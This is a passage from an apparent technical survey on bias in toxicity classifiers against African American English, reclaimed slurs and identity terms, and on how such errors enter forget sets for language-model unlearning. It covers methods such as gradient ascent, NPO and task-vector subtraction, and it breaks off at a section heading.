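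*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only African American raters who spoke AAE decided which emotions the tweets with strong AAE features expressed, which avoids the problem of doubtful labels. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of those tweets, compared with 25% of tweets in general American English. Profanity influenced the models and the raters from outside the group more than it did the AAE speakers. The results suggest that classifiers and outsiders misread the same words, though the study had only three AAE-speaking raters and measured anger rather than toxicity.

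Unitary's toxic-bert has a similar gap. Ghimire ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. For "identity hate", which is meant to capture attacks on a group, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. At every threshold between the extremes, the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets. Yet the median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so most would fall below any threshold a developer is likely to choose. The difference in averages comes from a minority of tweets with high scores, as one would expect if particular words were responsible. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but some of the high-scoring ones may be toxic. Ghimire also did not test the newer Detoxify models.

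### Pairs that share a word

HateCheck, the set of test cases that Goyal and colleagues used to compare their classifiers, includes pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or swear word. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce some of these pairs, including "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". A classifier that judges both sentences by the word "queer" alone will get one of them wrong.

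HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) tested four models, two of them commercial moderation services. Sabadin and colleagues report that accuracy on harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs was between about 18% and 40%, and that the commercial services did worst. All four models handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that swear words cause many of the errors on AAE, because the models had different targets. HateCheck tests for hate speech, which doesn't include ordinary swearing, while a label such as "offensive" or "toxic" often covers swearing by design. A developer who wants to remove hate speech could therefore avoid some false positives by choosing a hate speech classifier instead of a toxicity classifier. Reclaimed slurs would still be a problem with either, and so would playful insults, since the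 accounts of some prominent drag queens have scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Newer systems do better on HateCheck, but not reliably. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They measured how many harmless look-alikes each system flagged, including reclaimed slurs, mentions of identity groups and replies that quote hate in order to condemn it. They also measured how much implicit hate it missed, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The results for English and Arabic were:

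| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% | 4% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

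In English, the toxicity classifier ranked implicit hate above a harmless look-alike in 52% of pairs, which is close to guessing. PolyGuard, a guard model for seventeen languages, did so in 87%. Native speakers who judged the same English cases reached 99% on a comparable measure, although HateCheck includes only English cases on which most of them agreed.

The Qwen3Guard figures count only text that the model labelled "unsafe". When "controversial" text is also counted, as in its strict mode, the small version flagged 78 to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. A developer who chose strict mode to be thorough would put most of the harmless sentences in those languages into the forget set.

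These rates don't apply to ordinary text, since HateCheck consists of short invented sentences that are meant to be difficult. The guard models are also meant mainly for judging requests to a chatbot rather than finding hate speech. Two of the paper's three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it. They declare this interest, which is relevant mainly to their broader argument in favour of the kind of system Tuteliq develops. Anyone can check the error rates, because they come from public test cases and open models.

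### When one group gets both errors

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false positives and missed abuse, which researchers usually study separately, share a cause. A system that identifies harm by vocabulary will flag a community's harmless use of words it associates with harm, and will miss abuse of that community that uses other words. Their clearest example is PolyGuard in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless sentences than in any other language. It also missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, but no more than 6% in nine of the other ten languages. Native speakers told the hateful Arabic sentences from the harmless ones fairly well, so the sentences weren't unusually obscure.

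If a developer used such a system to choose Arabic text for unlearning, the forget set would contain harmless sentences about a group and leave out some of the abuse aimed at it. Changing the threshold would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

There is less evidence that both errors occur together for AAE. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that studies of false positives mostly concern varieties of English, while studies of missed abuse mostly concern languages with little training data. They also cite the study of raters' racist beliefs, but its link with AAE was too weak to add much. Harris and colleagues raise, but don't test, the related possibility that moderators may overlook real abuse of Black women or Black LGBT people among many false alarms in AAE. For identity terms, Borkan and colleagues found high BNSP values, which suggest that Perspective rarely missed abuse that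 named a group, so its errors there were mostly false positives.

A developer should therefore report both how often a classifier flags harmless text and how often it misses hate for each group. The first rate alone would make all three guard models look fair to Hindi in Latin script, because they flagged fewer harmless sentences in it than in any other language. But each model also missed more implicit hate in it than in any other language, between 40% and 77%.

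The test also needs enough cases per group to distinguish real differences from chance. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten groups all had a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test cases per group, the highest and lowest measured error rates still differed by 9 percentage points on average. Detecting a group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others took about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference took about 800. Those figures assume independent cases, and sentences from one template aren't independent. A test with thousands of sentences from a few dozen templates is less informative than its size suggests.

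### How far the usual fixes work

The best-documented fix is to rebalance the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments with each affected identity term were no more often toxic than other comments of the same length. They measured the remaining bias by adding up how far the false positive rate for each term, $\text{FPR}_t$, was from the overall rate:

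$$\sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

The sum fell by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages didn't reduce it, so the improvement came from the identity terms rather than the extra data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

Jigsaw used the same technique for a later version of Perspective API. On template sentences, Borkan and colleagues found that the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The improvement was narrower than those increases suggest. By their figures, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored as more toxic than other harmless sentences in about 97% of pairs, compared with 98% before. On real comments, the bias fell mainly among short ones, where Jigsaw had added most of the new data, and changed little across comments of all lengths. Results didn't improve for short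 comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

Rebalancing is harder for a dialect than for an identity term. Wikipedia articles contain many harmless sentences with the word "gay" but hardly any sentences in AAE. Someone would have to collect AAE text and decide which of it was harmless, a judgement existing raters often get wrong.

Automated debiasing methods are meant to avoid the need for new labels. They typically reduce the influence of training examples that can be classified from a few obvious words, so that the classifier has to rely on something else. According to Harris and colleagues, Zhou and other researchers found that common methods of this kind reduced bias against AAE less than correcting the training data did. That is unsurprising if the labels are wrong, because a classifier that relies less on swear words will still learn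 from harmless AAE tweets labelled "offensive".

Relabelling addresses that problem directly. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, raters were asked whether an AAE tweet could offend someone. Giving them information about dialect reduced the share of "yes" answers by about a fifth, and giving them information about race reduced it by more than a quarter. The experiment did not measure the effect on a classifier trained with the new labels. Even with the added information, about three in ten answers were still "yes". Some of those answers may be right, and finding out would require raters who speak the dialect, as in the study by Dorn and colleagues.

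A developer can also switch to a better classifier. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard model flagged fewer harmless sentences than the small one and missed less implicit hate. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both errors. In Arabic, the larger model also flagged fewer harmless sentences, but it missed 63% of the implicit hate, compared with 50% for the small model.

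## Building the forget set: which text gets selected

Most collections contain far more harmless text than abuse, so a classifier that wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless text can still fill a forget set with it.

### From scores to a forget set

Every text that scores above the threshold enters the forget set. If that set is too large to use, the developer can take a random sample, but the proportion of harmless text stays the same.

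In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 comments, 5% are in African American English (AAE). Abuse makes up 5% of both the AAE comments and the rest, and the classifier catches 80% of it in each group. It also flags 10% of the harmless AAE comments and 5% of the other harmless comments. That gap is smaller than the gaps Sap and colleagues measured on tweets.

Of the 50,000 AAE comments, 2,500 are abusive and 47,500 are harmless. The classifier selects 2,000 of the abusive ones and 4,750 of the harmless ones. From the other 950,000 comments, it selects 38,000 abusive and 45,125 harmless ones. The forget set therefore holds 89,875 comments, of which 49,875 (55%) are harmless. Of its 6,750 AAE comments, 4,750 (70%) are harmless.

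If $p$ is the share of comments that are abusive, $r$ the share of abuse that the classifier catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{harmless share of the forget set} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

Harmless comments make up so much of the forget set mainly because abuse is rare. Even if the false positive rate for AAE were also 5%, 54% of the AAE comments in the forget set would be harmless. Doubling the rate to 10% raises that share to 70%. If only 1% of all comments were abusive, 87% of the whole forget set would be harmless.

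A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more abuse. It might, for example, cut the false positive rate from 10% to 2% for AAE comments and from 5% to 1% for other comments, but catch only half of the abuse.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments selected | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Harmless AAE comments selected | 4,750 | 950 |
| Other harmless comments selected | 45,125 | 9,025 |
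| Size of the forget set | 89,875 | 34,975 |
| Harmless share of the forget set | 55% | 29% |
| Harmless share of its AAE comments | 70% | 43% |
| Abusive comments missed | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The assumption that both rates fall equally may make the classifier look better than it is. Ghimire found that toxic-bert gave high scores to a minority of AAE tweets. A stricter threshold excludes high-scoring text last. If the AAE rate fell only to 3%, harmless comments would make up 53% of the AAE comments in the stricter forget set.

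### The C4 word list

Researchers have audited this kind of selection on web text, but they studied pretraining filters and guard models rather than forget sets. Their results are still relevant because a developer can use the same tools to choose text for unlearning.

The best-known case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), the web pages on which Google trained its T5 models. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally meant for filtering a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the rest, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

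Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of those pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be missing from C4 than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore text the list was meant to remove, but a developer who used the list to build a forget set would also include a good deal of writing about same-sex marriage and dating.

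The list removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues identified the dialects with a statistical model that Blodgett and other researchers had built from tweets, and the model may be unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked native speakers of AAE to check C4 texts that the model had labelled AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the model had assigned a 0.5 to 0.6 probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% figure therefore probably covers a mixture of AAE, song lyrics and pages about hip-hop.

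The list also removed some texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate for a language model to generate. They rated a larger share of the AAE texts inappropriate before the list was applied than after, although they often disagreed about individual texts. They still judged 29% of the AAE texts left in C4 inappropriate, and many of those contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks.

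### Newer filters and AAE

Model-based filters have replaced word lists in many datasets. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on web texts in African American English (AAE) and in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the AAE texts lower average scores, which made those texts more likely to be removed.

The 16 filters include language and quality filters as well as toxicity classifiers, so a developer can't conclude that 13 toxicity classifiers share the bias. The comparison uses average scores, so it doesn't show how many texts each filter would remove at a particular threshold. The AAE texts also came from the same unreliable dialect model.

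A second experiment used transcripts of conversations between AAE speakers, so part of its data did not depend on that model. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than AAE tweets or hip-hop lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. This fits the earlier evidence that particular words cause many of the errors on AAE. However, the transcripts, tweets and lyrics also differ in length and format, which can affect a filter's score.

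### Mentions of gender and region

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters and three guard models on sentences from about 100,000 web pages. The filters were the C4 word list, a list of slurs, a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. For each group, the table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning that group that each system flagged.

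| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
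| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The word list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often than mentions of cisgender people and men. The toxicity classifier hardly distinguished between them. Its result is the most relevant one for a developer who builds a forget set from toxicity scores, and it shows little sign of bias against transgender people or women.

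Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The word list, itself one of those filters, flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people in that set, not 77% of all sentences about them. The table therefore shows what kind of flagged text mentions each group better than it shows how often mentions of a group get flagged.

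Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter flagged and 91.3% of those a guard model flagged. Of the filters, only the toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it. One student wanted to keep that sentence because people with the condition might need the information.

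The 88.5% can't be used to estimate how much of an ordinary forget set would be harmless, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. Their sample therefore probably contained fewer clear cases of abuse than flagged text in general. The two readers, both interns on the research team, agreed on 85% of decisions (kappa 0.46). They were also judging whether to keep text in a dataset, which is different from judging whether it is toxic. A reader may want to keep an offensive political opinion while agreeing that it is toxic.

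### The Central American figures

For Central America, the word list, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard flagged almost every sentence, but the toxicity classifier flagged only 8%, and the slur list and HateBERT flagged almost none.

Adult pages are the most likely explanation. An advert for escorts or pornography would contain words from the C4 list, which is mostly sexual, and would break the guard models' rules on sexual content, but it would often contain no slurs or insults. The students' sample included adverts for escorts and webcam sites, though not specifically ones that mentioned Central America.

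Stranisci and colleagues don't report which pages the Central American sentences came from, so the explanation remains untested. Someone could easily test it by counting the websites and reading a few dozen sentences, which would also show whether a handful of sites produced most of them. The confidence intervals for the flag rates assume that sentences are independent, which they wouldn't be if one advert appeared hundreds of times.

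The figures matter for the choice of forget set even if adult pages explain them. A developer who wants to unlearn toxicity and selects text with a general guard model could end up with thousands of adverts that are sexual but not abusive. If many of these adverts name the same nationality, that word will recur across the forget set along with the sexual vocabulary.

### When a filter removes almost nothing

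In an earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found much smaller differences between groups. They identified the people named in five samples of web pages, about 128,000 mentions per sample, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Then they measured what share of the mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

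| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open-source classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Perspective API removed almost the same tiny share of each group's mentions. The other three filters removed more mentions of women than of men. Part of that difference comes from adult content. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the most common occupations in the full sample.

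The two audits contradict each other less than they seem to. The same word list flagged 2 to 4% of mentions in the earlier study and about half or more in the later one, but the later study counted only sentences that a filter had already flagged. Perspective flagged the groups at nearly equal rates, but this is weak evidence that it treats them alike. A sample held about 5,300 mentions of post-colonial women, so a rate of 0.11% means about six flagged mentions, and with so few, a moderate difference between groups could easily go unnoticed.

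The earlier study also counted only named people with an entry in Wikidata. Perspective's score for a sentence about a famous Black politician is weak evidence of how it would score a joke in AAE or the words "gay men", so the result doesn't conflict with the errors that Borkan and colleagues measured. It does show that a high threshold can leave most ordinary web text about prominent people unselected.

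A filter that removes few mentions can still remove the wrong ones. A tenth of a percent of a web-scale collection is a large forget set, and Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't measure how much of the flagged text was harmless. The forget set also depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by the classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, so two developers who both say they unlearned "toxic text" could have used largely different sentences.

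### Selecting the most typical examples

A forget set may be larger than an unlearning method needs. *Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping only the examples that are most typical of the forget set and least typical of the retain set.

The method starts with comments that already have toxicity labels. A language model turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small classifier learns to use these embeddings to tell comments labelled toxic from those labelled safe. The developer ranks the toxic-labelled comments by the classifier's output and keeps the highest-ranked ones, up to the budget.

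The output estimates a density ratio, which compares how common a kind of text is in the forget set with how common it is in the retain set. If $p_F(x)$ and $p_R(x)$ are the densities of text like $x$ in the two sets, and $\pi_F$ and $\pi_R$ are the shares of all comments that each set contains, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{p_F(x)}{p_R(x)} = \log \frac{P(\text{toxic label} \mid x)}{1 - P(\text{toxic label} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_F}{\pi_R}$$

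Mohanty and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of removals, removing the examples with the highest true ratio moves the training data as far as possible from the forget set and keeps it as close as possible to the retain set.

Selecting text by density ratio can greatly reduce how much has to be removed. In one test, the unwanted text was political posts from online newsgroups. The researchers retrained a model without some of these posts and measured how many they had to remove to bring it halfway to a model trained on none of them. Random selection required removing 62% of the posts, and density-ratio selection required 24%. With SalUn, an unlearning method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, the reduction was small, from 40% to 36%. On Jigsaw's toxic comments, density-ratio selection also generally brought models closer to one trained only on safe comments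 than the alternatives did.

The ten Jigsaw comments that the method ranks highest are all short and obscenely abusive. "Grow up. Kind regards." and a comment wishing another editor goodnight and good luck rank near the bottom, although both are labelled toxic. With a small budget, the method would leave these comments out, so it can reduce the effect of isolated labelling mistakes.

It can't correct mistakes that raters or classifiers make consistently, because the right-hand side of the equation depends on the label and not on whether the text is harmful. Suppose that 10% of all comments have a toxic label, and consider three kinds of comment:

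| Kind of comment | Share with a toxic label | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting to a friend with a reclaimed slur | 90% | 4.4 |
| Politely worded attack on the same group | 50% | 2.2 |
| Ordinary thank-you message | 2% | −1.7 |

The method selects the greeting before the attack because the greeting's labels are more consistent. A mislabelled thank-you message ranks last. Separating the two sets more cleanly would only make the ranking follow the labels more closely.

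The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. Mohanty and colleagues always score a comment with a classifier that did not see it in training, and in one of their runs a toxic-labelled comment outscored a safe-labelled one in 97% of pairs. But if the labels of the unseen comments contain the same error, a classifier that reproduces it is counted as correct. They do acknowledge a related limitation, that treating all unwanted text as one population ignores differences in severity and differences between harassment, threats and discrimination.

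### Targeting attacks instead of words

A developer can also define the forget set more narrowly from the start. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) tried to select text by its hateful arguments rather than its hateful vocabulary. They wrote short sentences expressing views they wanted to remove, such as a view typical of white supremacist rhetoric. They appended each sentence to the opening of a web page and used a language model to calculate how likely it was as a continuation. If it was likely, the page probably expressed similar views.

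Eleven employees of Cohere, where the researchers worked, read samples of the ranked pages. They found that 9.4% of the pages the method proposed to remove were harmful, compared with 0.7% of those it proposed to keep. But 83% of the pages it proposed to remove were harmless. As with the invented comments, harmless text made up most of the selection because harmful text was rare to begin with, and here it was even rarer.

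Another 5.9% of the proposed removals described hateful views without endorsing them or argued against them, compared with 0.8% of the pages to be kept. A page that refutes a racist claim has to discuss it, so the method can mistake criticism of hate speech for hate speech. The method also worked less well on sentences about sexism and homophobia than on political ones. The researchers eventually chose a threshold that removed only 3.7% of their data, but they don't report how much of the removed text was harmless.

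Detailed labels are another way to select attacks for the forget set. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that an existing toxicity classifier performed badly on old books and newspapers and seemed overly sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would have done no better in one newspaper collection, where "bitch" always referred to a female animal.

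The researchers rated each text from 0 to 3 on five scales, one for violence and four for prejudice based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A text gets 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively and 3 if it openly promotes hatred. The human raters ignored slurs and offensive terms so that the labels would depend on what a text expressed. The researchers then used Meta's Llama 3.1 to rate two million texts and trained a classifier on those ratings.

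With such labels, a developer could put only texts rated 3 for prejudice into the forget set and leave out swearing and historical descriptions of racism. The labels need more testing first. The human baseline covered only 15 passages, and Llama 3.1 tended to score descriptions of violent events above 0 for violence. Arnett and colleagues also didn't test the scales on AAE or reclaimed slurs.

### Human review near the threshold

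A developer can also have people check the comments with the most ambiguous scores. In the invented collection, 54,900 comments score between the original threshold and the stricter one. Of these, 15,000 are abusive and 39,900 are harmless. At thirty seconds each, reading them would take about 460 hours.

If the reviewers made no mistakes, the forget set would contain 40,000 abusive comments and 9,975 harmless ones. It would include as much abuse as the original forget set, but the harmless share would fall from 55% to 20% overall and from 70% to 32% among AAE comments.

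The remaining errors are harmless comments that score above the stricter threshold, which nobody reviewed because their high scores made them seem clearly toxic. Many of those in AAE probably contain a reclaimed slur or a swear word. A developer could instead have people read all 6,750 AAE comments in the original forget set, which would take about 56 hours. But finding them requires a dialect model, and checks by Deas and colleagues suggest that the usual one would return many texts that aren't AAE. It could also miss some that are. Having people who know the dialect read a random sample of the highest-scoring comments would at least show how common these errors are.

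Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other. If they come from the same pool as the original raters, they may simply confirm the labels.

### Selecting tokens instead of whole texts

A long text can be harmless except for one sentence. One of the lowest-ranked comments in the study by Mohanty and colleagues starts with a friendly greeting, discusses the copyright of magazine covers at length, and contains an obscene insult. If the whole comment goes into the forget set, the model may also unlearn some of the polite discussion.

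In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested selecting text by token, the word or part of a word that a language model reads and predicts as one unit. They wanted to keep medical knowledge out of new models without losing biology, and compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the medical tokens.

Token labels are hard to obtain, so they built them in stages:

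1. They took a model whose internal activations other researchers had already decomposed into thousands of features, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine.
2. They labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
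4. They trained a smaller, cheaper classifier on these labels and ran it on the training data.

In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the new model's context, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them. At the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token selection kept more of their biology ability than models trained on data with whole documents removed.

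A similar selection is possible in unlearning. For gradient ascent, the forget loss of a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ would become

$$L_F = \sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for all others. Minimising it makes only the selected tokens less likely. In the comment about magazine covers, these would be the words of the insult.

Rathi and Radford tested medicine, not toxicity. "Catheter" is a medical word in almost any sentence, but an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. They similarly note that filtered training data will still contain the words of toxic text in harmless contexts. A token classifier for toxicity might therefore mainly flag slurs and swear words, which are the easiest tokens to recognise. The forget set would then contain less of the surrounding AAE or conversation between friends, but it would still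 contain the reclaimed slur.

Their remedy for poor labels would also be risky here. They found that even a weak classifier can filter effectively if the developer lowers the threshold, which catches more of the unwanted text but also produces more false positives. When the unwanted text is medical, the model loses some knowledge of biology as a result. With toxicity labels, the forget set would include more harmless text by and about the groups that the classifier already over-flags.

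## How unlearning methods act on mislabelled text

Even a carefully selected forget set will probably contain some harmless text. An unlearning method applies the same formula to this text as to the abusive text, but the effect depends on the method. Some mainly make the model less likely to generate such text. Others change how the model represents it internally, which can also affect how the model processes it as input.

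### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent moves them along the gradient instead, so that the loss on the forget set rises:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F, \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $g_i$ for the gradient of one of the $N$ forget examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, use a standard approximation to estimate what one such step does to some other collection of text, $R$:

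$$\Delta L_R \approx \eta\, g_F \cdot g_R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \cdot g_R$$

Each forget example adds a term to this sum. The term is large if making the example less likely also makes $R$ less likely, and close to zero if the example and $R$ have little in common. For the invented comment about the quiet house, the term would probably be tiny when $R$ is a page on tax law and larger when $R$ is a set of harmless comments by other married gay men.

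Similar errors also affect the sum more than unrelated ones. Suppose each mislabelled comment about gay people has a gradient of length 1, with a component of 0.2 in a direction that all these comments share and a component of 0.98 in a direction that varies at random. In a single comment, the random component is about five times as large as the shared one, but averaging over 10,000 comments shrinks it to about 0.01 and leaves the shared component at 0.2. The update therefore acts mainly on what these comments have in common, whereas the gradients of 10,000 unrelated mistakes would mostly cancel out.

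Kim and colleagues tested forget sets with the wrong contents on a model that had learned facts about invented authors and then had to unlearn some of them. In one run, the forget set contained only facts that the model knew. In the other, it also contained an equal number that the model had never seen. After 60 steps, the model gave the correct answers about the known facts in the forget set a probability of 0.31 in the first run and 0.29 in the second, so the extra examples barely helped it forget. For facts about other people, which the model was supposed to keep, the probability fell from almost 1 to 0.66 in the first run and 0.41 in the second. The wording of the model's answers differed much less between the runs, with an overlap with the correct answers of 0.64 in the first and 0.61 in the second.

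Mislabelled jokes differ from facts the model has never seen, so the damage may not be the same size for toxicity. But the experiment shows that wrong examples can harm the model's performance on retained text without improving the intended forgetting.

*UPCORE* (2025) reports that outliers in a forget set cause a disproportionate share of the damage to a model's other abilities, and proposes removing them before unlearning. Like selection by density ratio, this filtering could catch isolated labelling mistakes but would probably miss thousands of similar mislabelled comments about gay people, because they wouldn't be outliers.

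Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which can grow without limit. The gradient at the model's output is proportional to $1-p$, so it becomes nine times larger as the token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. In the comparison by Ilharco and colleagues, gradient ascent left GPT-2 Large with no toxic outputs but raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.4 to more than ten billion. The model could no longer write a sentence, so errors in the toxicity labels hardly mattered.

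Under the same formula, text that the model already predicts poorly should get a stronger push from the start. If a model predicts African American English (AAE) less well than standard English, mislabelled AAE comments could influence the update out of proportion to their number. This is an inference from the formula, and the gradients inside the network also depend on other factors.

### Negative preference optimization

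Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, give its loss in a form that simplifies to

$$L_F = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

where $r$ is the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a setting. The gradient of this loss amounts to gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

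$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so a mislabelled comment gets the same push as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls to 0.18 when the comment is a hundredth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a ten-thousandth as likely. The falling weight limits the damage to the rest of the model, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models collapsed far more slowly with NPO than with gradient ascent. But the weight depends only on how far the comment's probability has fallen, so harmless text can end up as strongly suppressed as the abuse.

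In tests by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, NPO cut the toxicity of outputs by more than half in GPT-2 Medium but by only about a tenth in Google's Gemma 2B.

Examples that don't belong in the forget set can also weaken unlearning rather than misdirect it. To stop models favouring stereotypes, such as that a nurse is a woman, Liu and colleagues deliberately included some sentences in the forget set that contradict them. This slowed the unlearning and helped keep it from overshooting into the opposite bias. The added sentences differed from the stereotyped ones by only a few key words and were also in the retain set, so the forget and retain losses opposed each other. A harmless joke labelled toxic usually has nothing similar in the retain set to offset its effect.

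### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues' method subtracts a multiple of the task vector $\tau$, the change in weights that comes from training the model on toxic comments:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\tau$$

Training on the toxic data, including a harmless comment mislabelled as toxic, first makes the model more likely to write similar comments. Subtracting the task vector then moves the weights the opposite way. After a single small training step, this would match gradient ascent, because ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient and the subtraction flips the sign. Over many steps the two methods give different results, because the gradients tend to shrink as the model gets better at predicting the training comments, which keeps the task vector from growing out of control.

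Subtracting the task vector cut the share of toxic outputs sixfold, to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the vector's direction mattered. Training the original model on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2 (harmless comments) instead lowered the share only to 1.8%.

The task vector contains more than toxicity. Ilharco and colleagues trained a model on toxic comments, all with toxicity scores above 0.8, but it produced toxic text 57% of the time before the subtraction. The model had presumably also learned the style and favourite topics of people who comment on news sites, and the subtraction reverses that too.

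This was a greater problem in the larger Llama-2-7B. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting an ordinary toxic task vector couldn't reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Its proposed method compares the toxic vector with vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, whose training data included physics books, novels and instructions. It removes from the toxic vector whatever the vectors share, then subtracts only the remainder from the model.

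This should protect general language skills, but it may not protect text about marginalized groups. Physics books contain few harmless remarks about gay people, so a component for such remarks could look unique to toxicity. A model fine-tuned on harmless comments by and about gay people would be a more useful comparison.

### How DPO bypassed toxicity

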